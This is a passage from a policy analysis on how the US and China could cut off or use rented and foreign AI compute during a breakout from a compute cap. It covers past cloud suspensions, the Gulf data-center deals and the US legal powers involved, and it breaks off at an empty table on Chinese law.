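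**Withdrawing software and repairs** would do little to a run already under way. The chips would keep working with the software already installed on them, unless the software needed to check a license online. If each chip failed once a year on average and nobody could replace them, a cluster of 36,000 would lose about 10% of its chips in 36 days. The run would take about two days longer, provided the staff could build working servers from the parts of broken ones.

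**Stopping deliveries** affects only later runs, but the effect can be large. Before the November rule, the think tank IFP projected that the compute available to Chinese firms in overseas data centers would grow from about 1 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026, *Jensen Huang is back*). Since the rule, bankers have paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian site that would serve ByteDance. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that reduced access to compute could delay a future generation of the company's Hunyuan model.

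### How earlier suspensions went

Microsoft suspended and then restored services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, within 12 days. The European Union sanctioned Nayara on July 18, 2025 because the Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49% of it. Microsoft soon cut off Nayara's access to Outlook, Teams and other tools (Kanyer, *Microsoft Suspends Nayara's Digital Tool Access After EU Sanctions*). Nayara complained that Microsoft was withholding Nayara's own data even though its licenses were fully paid (The Week, *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court*, 2025).

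Nayara turned to the Indian company Rediff for email and sued Microsoft under India's arbitration law. On July 28 a Delhi High Court judge only notified Microsoft and set a hearing for July 30 (*Nayara Energy Limited versus Microsoft Corporation (India) Pvt. Ltd*, 2025). Microsoft restored the services on July 30, before the hearing (WorldECR, 2025), so the court apparently never decided whether the cutoff was lawful. Nayara had also reduced its refining, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes this to a lack of storage and to shipowners ending their contracts, not to the loss of email.

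A Chinese customer could likewise go to court in the host state, where judges may not recognize American sanctions. If the customer regained access after 12 days, its 36-day run would take about a third longer.

Accounts differ on who cut off the email of Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC). President Trump sanctioned Khan by executive order on February 6, 2025. JusticeInfo's *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC* recounts an Associated Press report from that May that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email and moved to the Swiss provider Proton Mail. Microsoft (2025) acknowledged the "disconnection" of a sanctioned official but said it had never suspended its services to the court.

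In February 2026, Microsoft executive Hugh Milward told British members of Parliament that the ICC had decided to cut off Khan's access. When one of them replied that Microsoft had been obliged to follow the sanctions and Khan had lost access as a result, Milward answered, "We did," and added that the ICC can switch its own users on and off (Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). Both accounts can be true, because an organization that fears losing its whole service has good reason to disconnect one person itself. In a breakout, Washington could put the same pressure on a cloud company, which might drop one Chinese tenant to protect the rest of its business.

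Staff at the International Criminal Court (ICC) backed up evidence in case Microsoft had to stop working with the court. On October 31, 2025, the ICC confirmed that it was replacing Microsoft Office with OpenDesk, a German open-source product. Microsoft was still a supplier after that announcement, according to JusticeInfo.

American cloud companies took more than two years to withdraw from Russia. After the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Microsoft suspended new sales and Amazon stopped accepting new Russian cloud customers, but many existing customers kept their services. In December 2023 the EU banned the supply of certain business and design software to Russian companies, with a deadline of March 20, 2024. Microsoft warned customers that they would then lose the affected products and "any data stored in them," according to Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft suspends access to cloud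 services for Russian companies*.

Even that deadline apparently slipped, and the shutdowns then began in stages, according to The Moscow Times' *Microsoft blocks Russian corporate clients from cloud services, vendor says* (2024). The Russian distributor Softline told customers to back up their data and offered to move them to Russian services. Oracle had left more abruptly. Its customers lost prepaid licenses, and customers and distributors ended up in court, according to The Record's *Russians will no longer be able to access Microsoft cloud services*. Many companies had still not switched by 2024, and large banks asked the government for time until 2027.

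Replacing office software is hard because thousands of employees have to change how they work. A laboratory training a model has few people to retrain and can copy its files easily, but it needs tens of thousands of chips that are hard to find elsewhere. The Russian case is therefore better evidence of how long governments and providers take to cut off access than of how well a laboratory would cope.

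### Saving a half-trained model

To resume training elsewhere, a laboratory needs a checkpoint, which includes the training program's running averages as well as the weights. A checkpoint for a model as large as Kimi K3 could take up about 45 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit link could send home in ten hours. If the laboratory sent one home every day, it would lose only a day or two of training in a sudden cutoff. However, these transfers could attract attention, because training normally involves little outside traffic.

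Customers have quickly moved far larger amounts of data. On August 6, 2025, the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Within days, the unit appears to have moved the data out of a Microsoft data center in the Netherlands, according to Davies and Abraham (2025) in *Israel/OPT*. The data amounted to up to 8,000 terabytes, according to the Guardian as quoted by Informationsstelle Militarisierung (2025), a German research group. That is nearly 180 times the size of the checkpoint. In 2022, Ukraine's government moved more than 10,000 terabytes abroad with Amazon's help, partly on suitcase-sized storage devices, The Irish Times (2022) reported.

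Microsoft disabled some of Unit 8200's services on September 25, 50 days after the first report and without a government order. It relied on its terms of service, which forbid mass surveillance, and on its own business records. *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, a message to employees from Microsoft president Brad Smith, says the company did not look at the customer's data. An operator who suspected a forbidden training run would face a similar problem, since power use and invoices can look the same for a permitted one. A 36-day run could also finish before a review as long as Microsoft's was complete.

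A saved checkpoint helps only if the laboratory has another cluster on which to continue the run. Suppose Washington stops a run on 36,000 B200s on day 24, with a third of the work left. Huawei's data center in Horinger could finish it in another 9 to 15 days, depending on utilization, if engineers had already adapted the training program to Huawei's chips. If they had not, adapting it could take weeks or months. Renting a new cluster abroad would take at least five weeks, by the earlier estimates for contracting and testing, and other operators would now be suspicious.

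A laboratory that moved its run to Horinger would probably give up secrecy, because inspectors under a cap would be watching a site that large. But Washington could not switch the site off, so a late cutoff might expose a secret breakout without preventing it.

### The rush to reserve chips in November 2026

Chinese companies tried to reserve foreign compute in November 2026 because they feared losing access to it. On November 12, four days before BIS announced the remote-access rule, Reuters reported that some had contacted data center operators outside China about reserving Nvidia capacity. A major Chinese cloud provider had discussed internally whether to do the same, and smaller laboratories were considering it (*Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026). The companies expected the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive to help the Remote Access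 Security Act pass the Senate. Traders inside China had also begun stockpiling restricted chips.

The story relies on three unnamed people and describes inquiries and discussions, not signed contracts. The companies wanted the chips for ordinary business, and there was no cap for them to break. Still, they reacted as one would expect customers to react when they think a supply is about to end, and a government considering a breakout would have the same reason to hurry.

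An example with invented numbers shows when a threatened cutoff would lead a government to start a training run earlier. The government thinks there is a 50% chance that its rivalry with the other side will turn dangerous. A forbidden model would be worth 100 to it if that happens and nothing otherwise. A run has a 90% chance of finishing, and the sanctions and lost trust from breaking the cap would amount to a loss of 30.

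Start now: 0.9 × 0.5 × 100 − 30 = 15

Wait and see: 0.5 × (0.9 × 100 − 30) = 30

Waiting is better, because half the time the government never has to break the cap. Now suppose there is a chance *p* that it will lose the chips while it waits:

Wait and see, under threat: 30 × (1 − *p*)

Once *p* exceeds 50%, the government does better by starting at once. But if the loss from breaking the cap exceeded 45, starting now would be a losing choice however likely the cutoff was. So a threat speeds up a breakout only when an immediate breakout already looks worthwhile. A long notice period makes this worse, because the government then knows how much time it has to finish.

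### Why Washington has more to cut off

Washington has leverage over most of the chips that Chinese firms rent abroad, because American companies designed them and the data centers want to buy more. This leverage extends even to DayOne, which began as the international affiliate of GDS, a Chinese data center company. DayOne is dropping a tenant because of an American blacklisting, and would need to do so to revive its plans for a US share listing.

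China could not quickly replace the rented compute it lost. Its leading chipmaker, SMIC, is running at 98% of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the newest Chinese chips, according to Kok and colleagues. China's fastest remedy would probably be to let in the H200s held in Hong Kong, but installing them would take months.

Beijing has few comparable ways to interrupt an American training run, because American data centers do not depend on Chinese accelerators and most are in the United States. China would have to respond outside computing, most obviously by restricting minerals. It refines most of the world's gallium and rare earths, which manufacturers need for some chips, motors and weapons, and it has restricted exports of both during trade disputes. Factories have stocks, so a new embargo would take months to hurt and would not stop a run already under way.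 It would also hit carmakers and defense companies, turning a dispute over one cluster into a much wider conflict.

### Deterrence and the incentive to hurry

The power to cut off rented compute could deter a breakout because the other side could stop it halfway. Beijing would risk losing both the forbidden model and the third of their compute that Chinese firms rent for ordinary work. The threat deters only if Washington detects the run early, operators or host states act within days, and the laboratory cannot easily continue at home. Beijing must also believe that its firms will keep their rented chips as long as they obey the cap, or it gains nothing by complying.

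That last condition is hard to meet. Even in Britain, a close ally, the chair of the Business and Trade Committee asked who could be sure that the White House would not suspend cloud services. Milward pointed to Microsoft's legal commitments and to a service that can run disconnected for a time. When another member raised Khan's email, Milward added that if Microsoft willingly cut off its customers, it "would not have a business for very long." This is a reasonable answer about what Microsoft wants, but it offers little reassurance about what Washington might order. Chinese firms have more reason for doubt, since the November rule restricted their rentals without accusing each firm of wrongdoing.

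The opposing argument is that the power to cut off rented compute makes a crisis less stable, because Beijing might start a training run early for fear of losing the chips. This assumes that the laboratory already has a cluster, prepared data and a working training recipe, that Beijing expects a cutoff whatever it does, and that a model trained in haste would be worth the consequences. Mistakes add to the danger, because if Washington cut off a permitted run on weak evidence, Beijing could treat that as a breach of the agreement and withdraw.

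The threat of a cutoff seems more likely to deter than to hurry a firm that has yet to find a cluster, since assembling one would take months and sellers are already turning such customers away. It would probably do more to hurry a firm that already has 36,000 chips running, because the firm's 36-day run could finish before a cutoff. Microsoft took 50 days to act against Unit 8200, and DayOne is taking up to 90.

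Negotiators could reduce the danger by agreeing in advance on a short pause. The operator would stop a suspected run within hours, keep the checkpoint on site and let inspectors examine it. If the suspicion proved wrong, the customer would resume the run after a few days and receive compensation. A pause would be easier to order on weak evidence than a permanent cutoff, and it would give Beijing less reason to rush. But operators would have to accept the inspectors' orders over their customers' objections, and Beijing would have to trust that a paused run would resume.

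## American chips in the UAE and Saudi Arabia

American companies have few AI chips running in the Gulf so far, and the US government could hardly use them in a breakout without the host government's consent. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), finished the first two buildings of a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi in December 2026, but they are not yet in service. Humain, a Saudi state company, is further behind. The number of chips could grow quickly because the UAE government and a short list of companies have been able to import advanced American chips without a license since July 2026.

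### The Abu Dhabi campus

President Trump and the UAE's president, Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled the campus in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a 10-square-mile site that G42 would build and operate with American companies. Hyperscalers would use it to serve people within 3,200 kilometers, nearly half of humanity. Officials now expect to spread the later phases over several sites because of Iranian attacks in the region, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times.

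The first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster costing about $30 billion. G42's partners are OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank, according to the UAE's ambassador in Washington (Al Otaiba, 2025, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*). OpenAI and Oracle are supposed to operate the cluster. Its users would include Emirati government agencies, Emirati companies and OpenAI's customers.

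It is unclear who holds title to the land, but this makes little practical difference because the host government and the owner of the buildings would probably act together in a crisis. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, who controls G42, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother.

The two finished buildings have room for 200 megawatts of computing and are entering commissioning, the testing before a data center opens, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reports that Khazna, the G42 company that built the two buildings, is also about to deliver a 100-megawatt data center in the emirate of Ajman.

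Humain's latest plan with Nvidia allows about 3.1 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 200 megawatts could run about 64,000 of Nvidia's GB300s, which are roughly as fast as B200s in 16-bit arithmetic. These chips would finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 20 days at 40% utilization. The full gigawatt would finish the same run in four days, or a run of 10^27 FLOP in 40 days. These figures are for full buildings, and it is unclear how many chips have arrived. A first batch had reached the UAE by July 2026, according to a Gulf News headline in Varghese's *UAE gets easier access to US AI chips*.

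Microsoft has had chips running in the UAE for longer. In November 2025 it said it had the equivalent of 21,500 A100s there, an older Nvidia chip, and licenses to ship the equivalent of 60,400 more. If Microsoft compares chips by their 16-bit speed, the total including the licensed chips is about 26,000 H100 equivalents, which together would need almost four months to perform 10^26 FLOP. Microsoft uses its chips there to give customers access to models from OpenAI and others, so they may not be in one cluster suited to training.

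### Humain's sites in Saudi Arabia

Humain belongs to the Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) reports that the state oil company Aramco also holds a 49% stake. The Saudi government controls Humain either way. Since its launch in May 2025, Humain has announced partnerships with Nvidia, AMD, Amazon, Cisco, Microsoft, Qualcomm and xAI, and its planned data centers could reach several gigawatts, according to Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026).

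Its definite projects are much smaller. In October 2026 Humain and Nvidia announced a plan for about 27,000 chips and up to 84 megawatts. Hancock (2026) reports in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* that installation was to start in the last quarter of 2026, with large deployments from mid-2027. According to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026), an unnamed American customer would use 50 of the 84 megawatts. That share would be about 16,000 chips, enough for 10^26 FLOP in 80 days.

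Humain and the Saudi developer DataVolt have also begun building the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5 GW campus at Oxagon, on the Red Sea coast, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). Oxagon is part of Neom, which the Public Investment Fund owns. Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain's first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026) reports that the campus's first customer is Nebius, a Dutch neocloud. Because Nebius rents its compute to other companies, the final users could come from almost anywhere.

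Elon Musk announced another 500 megawatts for xAI in November 2025. At the same density, that would be about 160,000 chips.

| | Stargate UAE, first 200 megawatts | Humain's main projects |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Abu Dhabi, title unclear | Saudi Arabia, partly at state-owned Neom |
| Buildings | Khazna, a G42 company | Humain, with DataVolt at Oxagon |
| Chips | Probably G42, perhaps American partners too | Probably Humain, perhaps some customers |
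| Operator | OpenAI and Oracle, with G42 | Humain and its partners |
| Users | OpenAI, Emirati agencies and companies | xAI, Nebius and an unnamed American company |
| In December 2026 | Buildings finished, testing under way | First phases starting, number of chips running unclear |

### How the security conditions developed

G42 gained access to American chips by giving up Chinese partners. It had invested in Chinese companies, including ByteDance, and used Huawei equipment. In 2023 Washington began requiring licenses to export advanced chips to the Gulf. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions* says the Biden administration offered American compute "with strings attached." G42 began replacing its Huawei hardware, according to an account republished by Vandenbroeck, and announced in February 2024 that it had sold its Chinese investments.

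Two months later Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, according to Semafor's *Microsoft expands in UAE with $15.2B in investment* (2025). The companies made security commitments to the US and UAE governments in an agreement they did not publish. The change covered only G42. Huawei and Alibaba Cloud were still doing business in the UAE in 2025, according to *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, a Reuters story published by KSL.

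The May 2025 framework between the United States and the UAE is public only as a short statement, the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025). It mentions "robust US security standards" without listing any. The governments would set up a working group within 30 days and make it easier for Emirati funds to invest in the United States. Reuters reported a more specific bargain, in which the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centers.

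Washington first licensed American companies. Microsoft received its approval in September 2025, while G42 reportedly had to wait. G42 responded that it could safely house and own the most advanced chips, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025).

In November, the U.S. Department of Commerce approved G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Each allowance equals about 80,000 H100s and could finish a 10^26 FLOP run in 37 days. The companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements," which the department did not specify and was still discussing with them when it announced the approvals.

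The governments' working group apparently held its first interagency meeting on March 26, 2026, ten months after the framework. UAE Preferred, a site that promotes business between the two countries, reproduces the official account. American officials called their commitments, including continued access to chips, "ironclad," provided the Emiratis could demonstrate compliance. The Emiratis wanted closer alignment with American technology while keeping their "sovereign decision-making."

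BIS then removed most of the licensing in July 2026. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) contains the full text of the rule, which lets three groups receive advanced chips without a license:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned corporations or contractors
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42, until April 6, 2027
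- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

Everyone else in the UAE still needs a license. BIS intends to look favorably on applications involving MGX, an Emirati investment company. To keep their status after April 2027, G42 and Core42 must become American companies or apply again. The law firm Steptoe points out that their status covers chips but not the military and dual-use goods that the rule opened to the other two groups.

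| Date | Step | Quantity | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Microsoft's agreement with G42 | None announced | Announcements only |
| May 2025 | US–UAE framework | 1 GW of a planned 5 GW | Short statement |
| September 2025 | Microsoft's licenses | 60,400 A100 equivalents | Microsoft's own account |
| November 2025 | Approvals for G42 and Humain | Up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents each | Short statement without the conditions |
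| July 2026 | License-free access in the UAE | No limit | Full rule |

The lack of a limit on the number of chips matters more than the reduction in paperwork. G42's allowance of 35,000 chips would have used about 110 of the 200 megawatts in the first two buildings. The company can now fill both buildings, and it has until April to import chips for later ones.

### What the conditions require and who can enforce them

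**Customer screening.** Under the May 2025 announcement, only American hyperscalers and approved cloud providers get the campus's compute, and the two governments work together on identity checks. The operator can enforce this by closing an account. BIS can punish a violation, but it would first have to identify the customer, and the Nscale case shows that a customer's name may reveal little. The July rule requires BIS's approval for a chip's recipient and for "all end users." A bank that only rents time from G42 would probably not need approval, but the remote-access rule would cover renting to a large Chinese customer.

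Physical and network security depends mainly on G42's own system, the Regulated Technology Environment. G42 describes it as a compliance framework approved under Commerce Department guidelines, and officials from both countries have called it a "gold standard." Its detailed requirements are not public. Guards, network engineers and administrators have to follow it every day, and many of them presumably work for G42. American partners on the site could notice lapses, but they have a commercial interest in keeping the project going.

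G42 and its partners are considering a "common operating picture" to make the system more transparent. This could be little more than a shared set of reports. If it let American officials see in near real time which chips were running and for whom, it would come close to what inspectors would need under a compute cap.

The November 2025 approvals required reporting, and BIS said it would monitor compliance continuously. The published July rule contains no comparable reporting requirement for chips that arrive without a license, and no security standards for the data center. Older commitments may still cover these chips, but outsiders cannot check. BIS stations an export control officer in the UAE, but one officer could hardly supervise a gigawatt campus.

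On **Chinese equipment and partners**, the political commitment is the clearest of any issue, but the published commitment is the vaguest. G42 can keep Huawei equipment out of its own buildings, but only the Emirati government can decide what Huawei may sell to the rest of the country.

**Reciprocal investment** is the easiest condition to check but the hardest to enforce. The UAE has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, and Emirati investors are already funding Stargate and have backed OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. If the money came slowly, Washington could complain or withhold future chips, but it could not reclaim delivered chips on those grounds.

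Washington's power is therefore mostly over future shipments. BIS can remove a company from the approved list, let the approvals of G42 and Core42 lapse, or refuse new licenses. The threat of withholding chips is strong while most of the campus is unbuilt, but it will weaken as the buildings fill, because only the operator and the host state could quickly shut down chips already installed.

### What Saudi Arabia has obtained since July 2026

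Saudi Arabia has gained money, customers and construction contracts since July, but not the UAE's new export status. Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026) noted at the time that no other Middle Eastern state, including Israel, had that status. Hancock's November account of the region's chip access also mentions a relaxation only for the UAE. Saudi Arabia is still among the countries for which BIS enforces the license requirement on advanced chips.

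Humain's October plan for 27,000 chips fits within its 2025 approval for 35,000 GB300 equivalents, so it needed no change in policy if the approval still stood. But in November 2025 Humain said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, which is 17 times the approved number, and the xAI site alone could need more than four times the approved number. BIS would have to approve these chips in stages, which gives Washington regular opportunities to set new conditions.

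Money may be as big an obstacle as licenses. Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that Saudi Arabia's National Infrastructure Fund agreed in November 2026 to lend Humain up to $667 million. According to Nexithon Technologies, up to $293 million would pay for chips using about 25 MW, and the rest would build grid connections for up to 1 GW. At the Nvidia plan's power per chip, 25 MW would run about 8,000 chips. Humain is also preparing to sell shares to the public. Hancock (2026) warns in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* that it may struggle to find enough customers.

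Amazon expected to open its Saudi cloud region in 2026 (Combs, 2026, *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco*), but a cloud region does not necessarily contain a large training cluster.

In a breakout, there would be more American chips in the UAE than in Saudi Arabia, but Washington would have more control over future deliveries to Saudi Arabia. This difference in control could disappear if BIS gave Saudi Arabia the same status as the UAE or if the Emirati approvals lapsed in April.

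### Extra American capacity or leverage for the hosts

One argument for the deals is that the Gulf sites are American capacity located abroad. The Gulf states have energy, land and money, while American developers wait for grid connections and face local opposition. An expert interviewed by The Cipher Brief says hyperscalers went to the UAE for energy and capital they considered scarce at home, although she worries about the result.

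The campus adds to American capacity if data centers in the United States are short of electricity, because chips in Abu Dhabi can then do work that would otherwise have to wait. But if the world is short of chips, each GB300 in Abu Dhabi means one fewer for data centers in Virginia or Texas. Both shortages exist in 2026, so the campus probably adds some capacity and moves some abroad. Senator Chuck Schumer raised the concern about losing chips in May 2025, warning that the deal "could undermine building the AI future in America" (The National, 2025). BIS said the July rule would not compromise the American buildout, but it published no limit that would ensure this.

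Critics also fear that China will gain access to the compute. The Cipher Brief's expert calls it a "massive national security asset" and points to both countries' deep ties with China. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, replied in 2025 that a security agreement and a "trust but verify" approach would easily solve the problem, because AI servers are "not like diamonds smuggled in a briefcase." He has a good point about smuggling, since inspectors can count racks, but counting racks would not prevent China from using the chips remotely.

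Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, has responded to critics of the July rule by calling some of the commentary inaccurate and saying the change would strengthen AI security, according to Combs (2026), in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*. The U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *U.A.E. Tech Leaders Discuss Next Phase of Bilateral AI Partnership* reports that he stressed at a business forum that control has to be "verified" and must cover export rules, cybersecurity, and physical and logical security. His argument is plausible to the extent that approval gives G42 something valuable to lose. But outsiders cannot necessarily check verification done by G42 and its partners, and the most important requirements remain secret.

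The third objection is about bargaining power. *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that Washington greatly relaxed its controls on the UAE without a clear return. One possible return is military help. BIS justified the rule partly by the UAE's help during the American campaign against Iran, and *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) notes the country's growing role in Washington's Iran strategy. If the chips were partly a reward for help already given, the United States gave up some of its leverage without gaining any new control over the chips.

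The administration also argued in 2025 that China would supply the Gulf if America did not. Just Security found this unlikely in the short term, because a planned export to Malaysia that year involved only 3,000 Huawei chips. Huawei still produces only a small fraction of the compute that Nvidia does. This weakens the argument for selling quickly and supports the recommendation in Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* that Washington set clear conditions and seek concessions from the Gulf states while they have no comparable alternative.

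The hosts have little leverage yet. Two hundred megawatts is less than 1% of the 24 GW that American firms owned at the end of 2025, and OpenAI or Microsoft could replace it. A finished 5 GW campus would give the UAE much more leverage. It could interrupt services for many countries by stopping the power for a week, and American companies would have a strong interest in persuading Washington to give way. But the UAE would lose future chips, its reputation with investors and perhaps American military support, so an open cutoff is unlikely. Quiet bargaining over new chip approvals or access to the best models is a more realistic danger.

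### Whether Washington could use the chips in a breakout

If the United States openly left a compute cap, the UAE would probably let it use the chips there. The UAE depends on American forces for part of its defense and on American companies for its AI plans, and it has invested in the laboratories that would train the forbidden model. But China is also a major trading partner and would press the UAE to stay out. The UAE could ask for something in return, such as access to the model.

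American control would depend on who owns the chips. Microsoft's chips are compute owned abroad, so Washington could instruct the company at home. If G42 owns the chips in Stargate UAE and OpenAI rents them, they fall into the category with the weakest American control, compute rented from a third-country firm. Having OpenAI and Oracle as operators would help because American staff could start the run, but they could not keep it going if G42 disconnected the building.

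If G42 became an American company, Washington might be able to give it orders, and its chips might count toward the American total under an owner rule. But the July rule does not define what becoming an American company means. Registering G42 in the United States would not satisfy the ultimate-parent test if its topmost owner stayed in Abu Dhabi.

The campus is a poor place for a secret breakout. It is one of the world's best-known AI sites, and inspectors would surely watch it. G42's staff would see the power use, and any system that showed American officials what the chips were doing might show Emirati officials too. The host government would then know about the violation and could reveal it. The laboratory would also have to send the model's weights to a foreign country, which would raise the risk of theft.

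The United States has little reason to accept these risks. If filled with GB300s, the first two buildings would hold the equivalent of about 146,000 H100s, a tenth of the compute at Colossus 2 in Memphis. A laboratory with a site like Colossus 2 would gain little speed from using the compute in Abu Dhabi and would have to deal with a second government.

The chips would be more useful for ordinary work. OpenAI could move customers' requests from American data centers to Abu Dhabi and use the freed chips at home for the forbidden run. The campus was designed to serve users across the region, so a rise in that traffic would look normal, and the UAE might not know it was helping. Inspectors would have to look inside the United States for a cluster that had switched from serving users to training.

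This indirect use could also undermine a cap that counted compute by territory. If the UAE stayed outside the agreement, American companies could move services there and keep their whole American allowance for training. The Emirati armed forces could also import as many chips as they could afford without using up anyone's allowance. Beijing would probably insist that a cap cover the UAE or count the chips American companies use there.

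## Legal power over a firm's foreign data centers

To use Microsoft's chips in Abu Dhabi for a breakout, Washington would give its orders to Microsoft in the United States. American law clearly lets the government make a company stop supplying a foreign data center or hand over data stored in one, but no statute clearly lets it make a company run a foreign data center for the state. Chinese law puts broader duties on companies, but it is no clearer about chips abroad.

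Legal power over a company's foreign data centers matters only if the company resists or wants protection from the customers whose chips it takes away. Even then, a government can often get what it wants by pressuring the company's executives and engineers at home.

### Three orders a home state could give

Suppose an American cloud company has a Malaysian subsidiary that owns a data center in Johor. The US government might order the parent to stop using the site, for example by closing a customer's account. It might demand data, such as customer records or a half-trained model. Or it might order the company to remove other customers and start a training run for the government.

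The company can obey an order to stop by withholding a service, and it can hand over data by copying files over a network. Either may break a local contract or privacy law, but both take little work in Malaysia. Using the site for the state, however, means running it at full power for weeks. The subsidiary would have to break its contracts with other customers, and if Malaysia had joined the cap, the subsidiary would be violating it on Malaysian soil.

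Under international law, governments may make rules for their own nationals abroad, but they generally may not enforce them in another country without its consent. A subsidiary's nationality is also unclear. Appleton (1984), in *Dresser Industries*, lists four proposed tests: where the company is incorporated, where its main office is, who owns and controls it, and where it does most of its business. The Johor subsidiary would be Malaysian under the incorporation test but American under the ownership test. In its 1970 *Barcelona Traction* judgment, on which state could bring a claim on a company's behalf, the International Court of Justice found that no absolute test was generally accepted. A branch office avoids this problem because it is legally part of the parent.

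Trade statutes mostly let governments forbid things. Powers to compel work are rarer, and legislatures usually write them for domestic industry.

### American law

| Law | Stop using the site | Hand over its data | Use it for the state | Reach abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Indirectly | Partly | Yes, at home | Doubtful |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Yes | Partly | Arguably | Implied, sometimes explicit in regulations |
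| CLOUD Act | No | Yes | No | Explicit |
| Export control law | Yes, for new chips | Partly | No | Explicit |

**The Defense Production Act** of 1950 comes closest to letting the government use a firm's data centers. Under *50 U.S.C. § 4511*, the president can require anyone able to perform a defense contract to accept it and put it ahead of other work. The president can also allocate "materials, services, and facilities." The government could therefore make a cloud company accept a contract for computing time and fill it before serving other customers. President Biden used the act in 2023 to make developers report their largest training runs, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

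The case for applying the Defense Production Act abroad rests on its general wording. The U.S. Code's definition of a "person" includes corporations and does not exclude foreign ones, and an American parent that controls its subsidiary's chips is arguably "capable" of supplying them. But American courts generally presume that a statute applies only within the United States unless Congress indicates otherwise. *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (Neenan and Nicastro 2023), a report for Congress, describes the act as a means of influencing "domestic industry." The Pentagon also negotiates arrangements with allied governments so that their companies will give its orders priority, and it would have little need to do so if the act already bound those companies.

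The U.S. Congress has repealed the title of its *Defense Production Act of 1950* that let the president requisition property, and most of the act's remaining powers expire unless Congress renews them. A separate wartime provision, the U.S. Code's *Industrial mobilization*, covers orders for "products or materials" and the seizure of manufacturing plants. This provision fits data centers badly because they sell a service and don't manufacture anything.

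The US government could place its order with the American parent company, which could free chips at home by moving ordinary customers' workloads to data centers in Abu Dhabi. The government might then not need to apply the act abroad.

**The International Emergency Economic Powers Act** (IEEPA) of 1977 gives the president a wider choice of actions. Most of these come from the Trading with the Enemy Act, an older law that now applies only in wartime. Corcoran, in *The Trading with the Enemy Act and the Controlled Canadian Corporation*, quotes the older text, which lets the president "direct, and compel" the "use" of property in which a foreign country or its nationals have an interest, as well as prohibit it. A landlord, customer or local shareholder would have such an interest in nearly any data center abroad. The president must first declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary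 threat" from outside the country, and a Chinese AI project would probably qualify.

Whether an IEEPA order covers a foreign subsidiary has depended on the regulations officials write for each emergency. *Taking Peacetime Trade Sanctions to the Limit* (Perlow 1983) shows how much these vary. The regulations that froze Iranian assets under President Carter covered American companies' foreign subsidiaries, but the accompanying trade embargo left out subsidiaries that were not banks.

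President Carter used IEEPA to compel action abroad in January 1981, when he directed American banks to transfer frozen Iranian funds, including funds held at their foreign branches. But a bank can transfer money with a few instructions, while a training run needs a whole site for weeks. A court might accept Carter's order as a precedent for compelling a training run abroad, but that would stretch the law considerably.

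**The CLOUD Act** of 2018 is the clearest of the American laws. When served with a warrant or other legal process, communications and cloud providers must hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control," whether the data are "within or outside of the United States." Washington could use the act to investigate a Chinese laboratory that rents from an American company. With the right order, it could get customer records from Oracle about ByteDance's cluster in Johor, and perhaps a stored checkpoint. If ByteDance alone held the encryption keys, Oracle could hand over only encrypted files.

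**Export control law** applies to a controlled chip wherever it goes. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) cites the agency's power over "exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)" of items under American jurisdiction. The US government can therefore forbid a Malaysian company to sell its Nvidia chips to another company in Malaysia. It has much less power over the continued use of chips that a company obtained lawfully, although knowingly using an illegally exported chip is a violation. BIS can attach reporting conditions to a license, but it cannot use export control law to make anyone run a training program.

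### Chinese law

| Law | Stop using the site | Hand over its data | Use it for the state | Reach abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
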